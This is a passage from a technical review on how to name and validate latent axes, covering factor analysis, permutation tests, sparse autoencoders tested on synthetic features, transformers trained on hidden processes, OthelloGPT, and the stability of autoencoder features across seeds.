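As when scoring recovery, the analyst pairs the axes of two fits one to one on half the cases and measures their agreement on the other half. The analyst then keeps the axes whose agreement passes a threshold set in advance.

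In *TOPol*, Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra (2025) tried such a filter on data with one known factor. They took a language model's activations for 9,986 Amazon reviews, sorted the reviews into 14 topics, and repeatedly divided each topic's reviews into two groups. The direction from one group's average to the other's is a candidate axis. Because the algorithm will divide any data into two groups, they kept only the 543 axes that reappeared when they split the data in half. In every topic, one of these axes lay close to the direction from low-rated to high-rated reviews (cosine 0.71 to 0.97), although the method never used the ratings.

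Recovering a known factor is a good check to run before trusting a method on unknown ones. But an axis can pass a stability filter without being what the method assumes it is. A long cloud of points with no gap will split across its longest direction every time, so a stable split doesn't prove that the reviews form two groups.

### Choosing a name and testing it

People often name an axis by looking at the examples that score highest on it, which can hide the fact that the axis mixes more than one factor. Suppose an axis is an equal mixture of length and width, which are independent and Gaussian. Among the 1 per cent of boxes that score highest, more than 99 per cent are longer than average, so an analyst who looks only at these boxes could easily call the axis "length". The middle of the axis reveals the mixture, because it contains both long, narrow boxes and short, wide ones. Drawing random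 examples from each tenth of the axis is safer.

The analyst should then write the name as a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "longer boxes score higher, and width makes no difference". *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) reports that Lara and colleagues proposed in 1992 that factor analysts treat a name as a hypothesis and test it against the variables that load on the factor.

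People who didn't choose the name can test it on new cases. In one design, they read the name and then, for each of 100 pairs of new boxes, say which box should score higher, without seeing the scores. No box is used twice. Someone guessing would get 59 or more right less than 5 per cent of the time.

Beating chance is a low bar, however. If the named property and the axis are jointly Gaussian with correlation r, testers who judge the property perfectly will be right on a share of pairs equal to

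1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.71, the correlation between length and the even mixture, this comes to 75 per cent. Both "length" and "width" would pass the test easily, but "length plus width" would score 100 per cent. Testing rival names on the same pairs is therefore more informative than testing one name against guessing.

A name also has to distinguish an axis from its neighbours. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) hides the true names of known variables and scores the names that a language model writes for them. In data from one vehicle drive, two of three unnamed speed channels received the same name. The scoring counted one of the three as identified and the other two as misses.

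### Names that come too easily

A name is no evidence that a factor is meaningful if the procedure names every factor. *FactorFlow* (2026), a visual tool for factor analysis, instructs a language model to write a label of one to four words, a description and a justification for every factor. The model is forbidden to omit any of them, so even a meaningless factor would get all three.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also uses a language model to name factors, here fitted to other models' test scores. The naming model gets summaries of only the tasks with the highest loadings. As the paper says, its numerical results don't depend on the labels. But it calls the factors "skills" throughout, so readers may reasonably take it as a finding that the factors are skills, though nobody has tested this.

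People also have trouble naming axes. *Extracting Features from Ratings* (2011) warns that freely chosen labels vary a lot between people, and gives "NOT Monty Python" as an example of a questionable label. An axis's direction is arbitrary, so people naming it may be looking at the end where a property is absent.

In *Author Name Co-Mention Analysis* (2013), two social scientists who hadn't written the paper interpreted factors based on which authors' names appear together. When an hour's discussion produced no clear agreement, the paper added a question mark to the label, as in "Biographies?". The most doubtful factor turned out to be an artefact of the data, which didn't separate different authors with the same name. Requiring a confident label would probably have hidden this problem.

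### Finding a match by searching many labels

An analyst can also name an axis without asking people, by correlating it with a table of measured labels and choosing the label with the highest correlation. With 100 data points and 50 unrelated labels, the best absolute correlation is typically about 0.25, even if the axis is pure noise. The usual 5 per cent threshold for a single correlation is about 0.20, and at least one of the 50 labels will pass it in 92 per cent of such searches. Comparing ten unrelated axes with the same labels makes 500 pairs and raises the typical best correlation to about 0.32.

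A permutation test corrects for the search by repeating all of it on shuffled data:

1. Compute the absolute correlation for every pair of axis and label, and record the largest, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of the label table. Each row keeps its 50 values together but now belongs to a different data point.
3. Repeat the whole search and record the new largest correlation.
4. Do this B times, for example 1,000.

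The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a maximum of at least T) / (1 + B)

*Excess Separability* (2026) uses this formula for a search over a language model's layers. For one axis and 50 independent labels, the best correlation must reach about 0.32 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A best correlation of 0.25 would have a p-value of about 0.5.

Shuffling whole rows preserves the correlations between labels, which matters because 50 near-synonyms are less likely to produce a chance match than 50 separate properties. *Speeding up Permutation Testing in Neuroimaging* (2015) points out that the distribution of the largest of many correlated statistics usually has no known formula, so shuffling is the practical way to find it. *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* (2020) proves, for a related test on data streams, that the false-alarm rate can't exceed the chosen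 level.

The guarantee depends on the data points being interchangeable when there is no real link. Consecutive words in a story are not interchangeable, so an analyst with such data should shuffle whole stories or long blocks. The shuffled searches must also repeat every choice the analyst made by looking at the labels, such as taking logarithms or changing the number of axes. A small p-value shows only that some link exists, so the even mixture of length and width would pass the test with either name.

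### Personality items grouped by their wording

Yanitski and Westbury tested whether the wording of a questionnaire contains the factors that psychologists wrote it to measure. They used 50 statements, ten for each of the Big Five personality domains, such as "I am the life of the party" for extraversion. They used the language model Qwen3-Embedding-8B to turn each statement into 4,096 numbers that represent its meaning. They then computed the similarity of every pair of statements and applied factor analysis to the resulting table, without using anyone's answers.

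The analysis kept five factors. The software matched each factor to the domain whose items had the highest average loading on it, ignoring signs. The table counts the items that load most strongly on each factor:

| Factor's matched domain | Openness items | Conscientiousness items | Extraversion items | Agreeableness items | Neuroticism items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
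| Conscientiousness | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extraversion | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Agreeableness | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuroticism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Yanitski and Westbury measured the overall match with normalised mutual information, which is the information two groupings share divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. It runs from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. Knowing an item's factor supplies 1.21 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify its domain, and the normalised value is 0.527. In 1,000 random shuffles of the domain labels, the value never exceeded 0.292. The wording contains information about the domains, but not every domain has its own factor.

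The best match for a factor can be misleading. The factor matched to agreeableness has more extraversion items than agreeableness items, and its average loading was only 0.045 higher for agreeableness than for extraversion. All ten of its items describe the absence of something, such as "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". "Statements of what a person lacks" would describe the factor better than any of the five domain names.

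Yanitski and Westbury also compared the factors with those from 874,434 people's answers, where every item loaded most strongly on its own domain's factor. The similarity between the two sets of loadings (1 means the same pattern) was 0.92 for openness, 0.84 for conscientiousness and 0.80 for neuroticism, but only 0.64 for extraversion and 0.52 for agreeableness. Items can be similar in wording without being answered alike, or the reverse.

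Yanitski and Westbury chose the 8B model because it was the only one of three sizes for which two main criteria both indicated five factors. This choice relied on knowing the expected answer, but it didn't inflate the reported match, since the 4B model scored 0.693 with five factors. Another analysis shows how much a search can inflate a match. They grouped the items using only the first part of each list of 4,096 numbers, at 148 different lengths. Agreement with the domains ranged from 0.193 to 0.704, compared with 0.454 for the full list. They used the domain labels to help select the length, and they acknowledge that 0.704 is the peak of a noisy curve, not an independent confirmation.

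### Brain-derived axes and lists of word properties

*Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) uses published lists of word properties to search for labels for its axes. The axes come from magnetic recordings of the brains of 12 people as they listened to 60 stories. Andric measured how closely the rhythms at different sensors were synchronized, and trained a regression to predict these patterns from word features, including frequency and part of speech. Andric then averaged the predictions for each word to build an "atlas" with one brain pattern per word, and used ICA to extract 20 axes, a number fixed in advance.

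Andric ran 60 tests of axes against outside word ratings, such as concreteness and emotional tone, and 25 remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Andric compares this with the three expected by chance, but that figure is for uncorrected tests at the 5 per cent level, so the comparison, if anything, understates the result. The correlations are tiny, however. The strongest for concreteness was −0.128, so the axis accounts for 1.6 per cent of the variance in the ratings. By the Gaussian formula for pairs, using the axis to rank words by concreteness would put about 54 per cent of word pairs in the right order. With thousands of words, a correlation can be statistically significant even when it is far too weak to justify naming the axis.

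A different axis correlated at 0.51 with word frequency across 13,632 words, but frequency was one of the features Andric used to predict the brain patterns. When the atlas was rebuilt without frequency, the matching axis correlated at only 0.19 with the original. Andric therefore calls the axis supervised. Neither a permutation test nor a refit with a new seed would have detected this problem, because the link is real and returns every time. Anyone who tests a name against outside labels should first check that neither the labels nor close relatives of them were used to build the axes.

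The axis that Andric associates with living things was more robust. Animate and inanimate words still differed on it by about half a standard deviation after controls for frequency, length and how surprising the word was. Removing the features taken from a language model also left the main axes largely unchanged, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 between the old and new versions.

### Factoring a table of similarities

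Some data come only as similarities, such as people's judgements of which objects are alike. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, describe such a table S by

S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per object and one column per axis, and none of its entries can be negative. Without that rule, any rotation of W would fit equally well, as in factor analysis. With two axes, the rule places every object in the positive quarter of a plane. If some objects lie on each axis, any small rotation pushes some of them out of the quarter, so the axes can't turn. If all the objects lie between 30 and 60 degrees, the axes can turn by up to 30 degrees either way. The simulations fit this picture. The method recovered known axes accurately when each object belonged to only a few of them, and less well as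 the axes overlapped more.

Mahner and colleagues refitted each real data set from 30 random starts. They matched axes on half of the objects and measured agreement on the other half, and average reliability ranged from 0.82 to above 0.99. All 30 runs used the same similarities, so these figures show that the starting point mattered little, but not that new participants would produce the same axes.

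The number of axes is less certain. The method produced 35 axes from 4.7 million judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out, while an earlier model called SPoSE has 66. They predicted new judgements with 63.97 and 64.12 per cent accuracy, respectively, so accuracy is little help in choosing between 35 named properties and 66. Mahner and colleagues warn that surplus axes may look meaningful even when they reflect only noise.

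They also applied the method to word associations and used the resulting 268 axes to predict ratings from separate studies. The rank correlations ranged from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for emotional tone. This is good evidence that the axes carry information beyond the original data, but it doesn't support any single axis's name, because each prediction could draw on all 268.

### Stable axes that nobody can name

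Even a careful procedure can produce an axis that returns in every fit but has no everyday name. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of factorisation to 162 image-recognition and related models and found many nameless axes. They scored each of 8,100 axes by how consistently it recurred in the other models. For 1,059 of the axes, outside raters looked at the 64 images that scored highest on each axis and decided whether they shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. The raters chose "neither" for 78 per cent of the axes that recurred least and 4 per cent of those that recurred most.

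One view is that a nameless axis is a failure, because people fit these models to understand data and an axis that nobody can describe doesn't help them. It may be a mixture that the method's built-in biases reproduce in every run, or an artefact like the factor made of confused author names. Most nameless axes rarely recur, which supports this view.

On the other view, the axis captures something real in the data that we lack a word for, just as an analyst with no concept of density would be unable to name a density axis. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how widely an axis recurs and how much it contributes to reconstructing a model's similarities. Keeping only the nameable axes would therefore leave out much of how the models organise images. The raters also saw only the top images, so they may have missed properties that are visible only along the whole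 axis.

Which view is right depends on what the analyst claimed. If the aim was to recover stated factors, a nameless axis does not count as recovery, however stable it is. If the aim was to describe the data, the axis belongs in the description once it has reappeared in new samples and a search for artefacts has not explained it. The analyst can also try to predict the axis from several labels at once. For example, length and width together would perfectly predict the axis that mixes them evenly, which would show that it is a combination. If no set of labels predicts an axis, but the axis predicts something outside the data, it is a good candidate for a new factor. Until someone can describe the axis, labelling it with a number and a set of examples is more honest than guessing a name.

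Sometimes researchers find a plain description for an axis later. Of Gomez and colleagues' 543 stable axes, 106 were nearly perpendicular to the direction of review ratings. This is partly because the method makes the axes within a topic perpendicular to one another. But one of the 106 separated reviews of computer accessories from reviews of audio equipment, a clear contrast that nobody had specified in advance.

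### What intervention can add

All the tests so far rely on correlations, which can't separate properties that usually occur together. For example, an axis that followed only the thickness of Armstrong's boxes would also predict their width. Making a box wider while keeping its thickness the same would show which property changes its score on the axis. Yanitski and Westbury cite Borsboom and colleagues' stricter view of measurement, that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the test's results. Intervening on the attribute provides the most direct evidence for such a claim.

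When a model generates data, the analyst can also shift the model along an axis and observe how the output changes. Andric did this with the word-frequency axis, using regression to find the direction in the activations of TinyLlama, a small language model, that best predicted scores on the axis. Andric then added that direction to the activations while the model wrote text from 50 prompts. Moving from one end of the axis to the other changed average word frequency by 0.92 standard deviations, whereas a random direction had no detectable effect (−0.02). This shows that the direction influences word choice, which a correlation could not have established.

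The effect is weaker evidence for the name than its size suggests. A direction computed from the 50 most frequent and 50 least frequent words had a larger effect, 1.67 standard deviations, and was almost perpendicular to the brain-derived one. At least two very different directions can therefore change word frequency, so the name doesn't identify a single direction. In another model, GPT-2, steering along the brain-derived axis had no detectable effect. The experiment intervened on a language model, so it can't show that word frequency causes the brain patterns.

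Intervening on a mixed axis can seem to confirm its name if the analyst measures only the named property. Raising an even mixture of length and width makes boxes longer, as expected from the name "length", but also makes them wider by the same amount. The analyst therefore also has to measure the properties that should not change.

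## Tests on AI models with known internal structure

A language model may need to keep track of thousands of properties of a text, such as its tense, language and subject, but an activation with 768 numbers has room for only 768 axes at right angles to one another. In this literature, a feature is a direction that the network adds to an activation when some property is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

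Suppose a network has to fit three features into two dimensions and uses the directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so the single positive value identifies the active feature. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and each feature appears at half its true strength. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel out, and the activation is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

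Extra dimensions reduce the overlap between directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) placed 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, and the absolute cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour was only about 0.15 on average. But PCA returns at most one axis per dimension, so it can't give each of these directions its own axis.

When an unsupervised method fails to find a factor in activations, either the network doesn't represent the factor or the method missed it. The tester knows which factors are present in artificial activations, but needs separate evidence for a trained network, such as a probe trained with labels on the same activations. If the probe can predict the factor, the unsupervised method missed it. If the probe also fails, the cause remains unclear, because the probe may have been too simple.

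### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns more axes than the activation has dimensions, but uses only a few of them for any one input. In its standard form, it computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation x into m numbers, called latents. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the directions d₁ to d_m, which form the dictionary. W, b, c and the dictionary are all learned by minimising

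‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength.

In this example, the three directions above are both the dictionary and the rows of W, b and c are zero, and λ = 0.1. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU leaves the latents 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is just the penalty of 0.2. Reducing the first latent to 1.95 would lower the loss to 0.1975, so this penalty makes latents slightly too small.

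The penalty can also determine the rotation of the axes. Suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the first is active, with strength 1. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees can reconstruct the activation perfectly, but it needs two latents of 0.71 each, which sum to 1.41 instead of 1. The penalty therefore favours the true directions, much as simple structure does in factor analysis. But if the two features always occur together, the activation is (1, 1). The true directions then need latents that sum to 2, while a single latent along the diagonal needs only 1.41, so the penalty favours the mixture.

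L0 is the average number of active latents per input. Newer SAE types control it more directly. TopK keeps the K largest latents for each input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of K per input across a batch. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs have nested dictionaries, and each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

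### Correlated features and the wrong sparsity

In an easy test, an SAE can recover every planted feature if its L0 is right. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) planted 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition. The features were correlated, and an average of 11 were active per input. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, but many of its latents were still correct.

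The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73. A dictionary of the true features, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88, so selecting by reconstruction error would have favored the SAE over the correct dictionary.

A calculation with two features at right angles shows why. Suppose the first feature is active alone in 40 per cent of inputs and both are active in 20 per cent, always with strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. If its latents point along the true feature directions, it misses one feature whenever both are active, so the average error is 0.20. Turning the first latent 22.5 degrees towards the second feature raises the error from 0 to 0.15 when the first is active alone, but cuts it from 1 to 0.29 when both are active. The average error falls to 0.12.

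Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, they initialised an SAE with the correct dictionary but gave it an L0 of 1.8. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and training added a bit of that feature to the latents for the other four. When they made the correlations negative, training subtracted it instead.

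An analyst with real activations doesn't know the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions as a guide, because it was lowest at the true L0 in their tests. This method requires no labels, but it relies on the true features being close to perpendicular. Starting with a high L0 also helps. An SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 found the right features, while one that began at 2 never fully recovered.

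### High variance explained, few features found

Setting the correct L0 isn't always enough for an SAE to recover features in superposition. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data.

When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

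A large dictionary can explain a lot of variance without containing the true features. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with any given activation, so it explains about 12 per cent of that activation's squared length. Twenty directions chosen well from the same 3,200 can explain most of the squared length.

In a second test, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four SAE types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features while the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. The most frequent 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all the times a feature is active, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly every rare feature.

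SynthSAEBench adds more of the structure that researchers expect in real networks. Some of its 16,384 features are correlated, and others form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real models also contain more features than any SAE has latents. For each latent, they found the planted feature with the closest direction and used F1 to score how well the latent detected it. F1 combines the share of the latent's detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects.

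The best SAE, a Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Both worked from the same kind of activations, so missing information can't explain the SAE's lower score. The SAE's score also overstates how well it recovers the features, because it is an average over latents, which ignores features that no latent matches and can count the same feature twice. The benchmark's MCC also leaves out features, covering only a quarter of them with 4,096 latents, and it averages the cosines between paired directions rather than the correlations between factors and axes.

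Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain the remaining part of the activation, explained the most variance but scored poorly on F1 and MCC. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, these SAEs explained more variance while both recovery scores fell. Stronger correlations between features also tended to raise the variance explained and to lower F1 slightly.

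All these tests assume, as SAEs do, that features are linear directions and that only a few are active at once, so an SAE's failure is more informative than its success. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the SynthSAEBench features to check whether the indirect scores that researchers apply to language models rise when an SAE recovers the true features better. There is reason to doubt this, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some parts fixed at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such scores.

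### Transformers trained on a hidden process

No network produced the activations in those tests, but researchers can also train a real network on sequences from a process whose hidden states they know. These networks are mostly small transformers, the type used in most language models, and they learn to predict the next symbol, or token, in a sequence.

One such process, Mess3, moves at random among three hidden states and emits one of three tokens at each step. The token is a noisy clue to the state, so an ideal predictor keeps a probability for each state. This list of probabilities is its belief state. Suppose all three states are equally likely, and state A emits token "a" with probability 0.8, while B and C each emit it with probability 0.1. After an "a", the belief state is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The three probabilities add up to one, so every belief state is a point in a triangle, and a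 network needs two dimensions to represent it.

To test whether transformers represent belief states, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) fitted a linear map from their activations to the correct belief states. According to *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the final-layer activations linearly encoded something close to these states. Because the fit used the correct belief states as labels, it is evidence that the network represents them, but it doesn't show that an unsupervised method would find them.

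In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes at once and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Three were Mess3 processes, and each of the five took two dimensions to track. Nothing in the training data showed that a token had five parts. A network would need 10 dimensions to track the processes separately and 242 to track them jointly.

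A linear fit recovered the belief state of every process, but it couldn't show whether the network represented the processes jointly or separately. The fit would work even with a joint representation, because a linear map can add the probabilities of every combination in which the first process is in state A to get the probability of A.

The number of dimensions was more informative. The predicted number was 10 if the network tracked the five processes separately and 135 if it tracked them jointly. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. Shai and colleagues also varied one process at a time while holding the others fixed, and used PCA to find the dimensions in which the activations changed. The counts for the five processes added up to 14, and the processes together occupied 12 dimensions, so their dimensions overlapped only slightly. The result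 was similar in a network with 480 dimensions, enough to hold the joint representation.

The network thus gave each factor its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. This may partly reflect a bias in how transformers learn. When Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, tracking each factor separately was no longer enough to make the best predictions. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions early in training, and expanded them later if there was a lot of noise.

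Separate subspaces do not count as recovery as defined here, because each factor takes up two dimensions and nothing singles out particular axes within its subspace. Shai and colleagues also used the known processes to locate the subspaces, and they say that finding them without supervision will require new tools.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether a network uses such subspaces. They trained transformers on two processes that influence each other, and linear probes recovered the belief states almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. They then edited only one process's subspace, replacing the belief about that process with the belief from a different sequence. The edit moved the network's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to those of an ideal observer with the new belief. This is stronger evidence of representation than a probe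 can provide, because the network's output depended on the edited subspace. But the edit didn't work well for every pair of processes they tried, and it too required knowing the processes.

Levinson (2026) addressed the discovery problem in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, using a transformer trained on five processes of the same kinds as Shai's. Levinson trained a sparse autoencoder, grouped its latents by the subspaces their directions span, and fitted a shape such as a triangle to each group. In the best configuration, each process matched a different group, and the groups predicted the true belief states with R² values of 0.89, 0.72, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.31 (mean 0.61).

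This is partial recovery of subspaces rather than single axes, because individual latents responded to particular regions of a triangle and several were needed to cover one factor. Levinson tried 13 values of K for the SAE, and an analyst who couldn't compare the results with the true belief states might have chosen a worse one. It is also unclear whether the 0.31 is due to the network or the method, since the network predicted only 7.1 per cent of tokens correctly (guessing would get 0.2 per cent). A supervised probe on the same activations could help settle this.

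Levinson also plotted the activations on their principal components and saw several processes in every plot. He took this to mean that the network stores the processes along shared directions. But PCA can mix perpendicular subspaces when their variances are similar, so the plots alone don't show that the subspaces overlap.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic design, in which a hidden variable with eight states steers a language model as it writes natural-looking text. The researchers calculate what an ideal reader would believe about the state at each token, so the belief states are known.

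### Board-game models

Board games provide a different kind of known answer, the state of the board. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. It receives only lists of moves, but the rules determine what is on every square after each move, so researchers can label the squares exactly.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested SAEs on OthelloGPT and a similar chess model. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and introduced two scores. For coverage, they find the latent that best detects each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, and average the F1 values. For board reconstruction, they first identify the latents whose activation correctly indicates a property at least 95 per cent of the time. They then predict that property whenever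 any of those latents is active, and compute F1 for the whole board.

Coverage comes close to testing the single-axis claim, although the same latent can be the best match for two properties. Board reconstruction is a looser test, because ten latents that each detect a square's contents in a different situation can score as well as one latent that detects them in every situation. Both scores depend on the researchers' list of properties. For example, a latent that indicates "this disc belongs to the player to move" tracks a clear factor but would be a poor detector of black discs, because the player to move keeps changing.

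Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no clear difference between Matryoshka SAEs and four earlier types on Karvonen's two scores. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the others at an L0 of 150 or less, and somewhat worse at higher values.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports results from a supervised probe and eight types of unsupervised SAE on the same layer of OthelloGPT. The probe classified every square as empty, mine or theirs, with 99.4 per cent accuracy in games it had not seen. The SAEs all had 8,192 latents and an L0 of roughly 180 to 260, and their F1 values for board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The probe's accuracy shows that the layer contains the board, so the low scores are failures of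 particular SAEs, not of the network. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the probe's score can't be compared exactly with those of the SAEs. The researchers also used board labels to choose the target L0, which an analyst without labels couldn't do.

A probe's success doesn't prove that the network uses the board. Cao and colleagues cite direct evidence of use from earlier experiments, in which editing OthelloGPT's internal board changed its next move. They also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that a version trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. A probe can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on a network that doesn't treat identical boards alike.

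Cao and colleagues also looked for a property that changes from move to move, namely whether the latest move was legal. A supervised probe scored 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of ranking a random illegal move above a random legal one. Their unsupervised measure used the distance between consecutive activations, which tended to be shorter than usual around illegal moves. It scored about 0.68 on the raw activations and 0.75 on the latents of the best SAE. The test sets were different, but the activations evidently contain more information about legality than this measure extracts.

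## Unlabelled features in large language models

Nobody has a complete list of the properties that a language model tracks in ordinary text, so researchers can't score its latent axes against known answers as they could with OthelloGPT. They can still check whether an axis reappears when they refit the model, whether it looks better than one from a network with random weights, and whether changing it changes the network's output. Most of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

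### Refitting with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and saw the same text in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42 per cent of the latents were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B.

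Matches this close don't happen by chance, since random directions in 768 dimensions, like those in SynthSAEBench, typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with their closest neighbour. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees, so an even mixture of two perpendicular features would count as a match for either one. This probably matters little here, because the cosines formed two separate clusters, one high and one low.

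The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to describe, so a latent with a convincing description can be missing from another run. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test, but its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10.

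In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the dictionaries were half the size, the network was different and the encoder directions didn't have to match.

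Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it returned in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5 per cent. The shares depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
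| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Stability is a poor way to choose between these types, because the ReLU version is the most stable but reconstructs the activations worst. The same trade-off appeared among TopK SAEs, where raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased both the variance explained (from 86.2 to 90.2 per cent) and the unstable share (from 5.3 to 11.8 per cent).

### Why some latents don't return

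Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent of those for stable latents. Longer training reduced the share of latents that were unstable, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

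One explanation is that different runs find the same region of the activation space but divide it differently. For example, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in a plane using positive amounts. Another run could find the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees within that plane. Each direction would have a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterparts, so all three would count as missing even though both runs had found the plane.

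Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with planted features. They put 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a shared plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, in directions that matched the planted ones. They found the 20 only about a quarter of the time, although they found the plane more consistently.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable directions had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59 to 65 per cent). The main directions of this region in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well, but a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 per cent of the variance of any directions spread evenly through the space. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises from a shared region.

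### Changing the size of the dictionary

Some researchers expected that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 that ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

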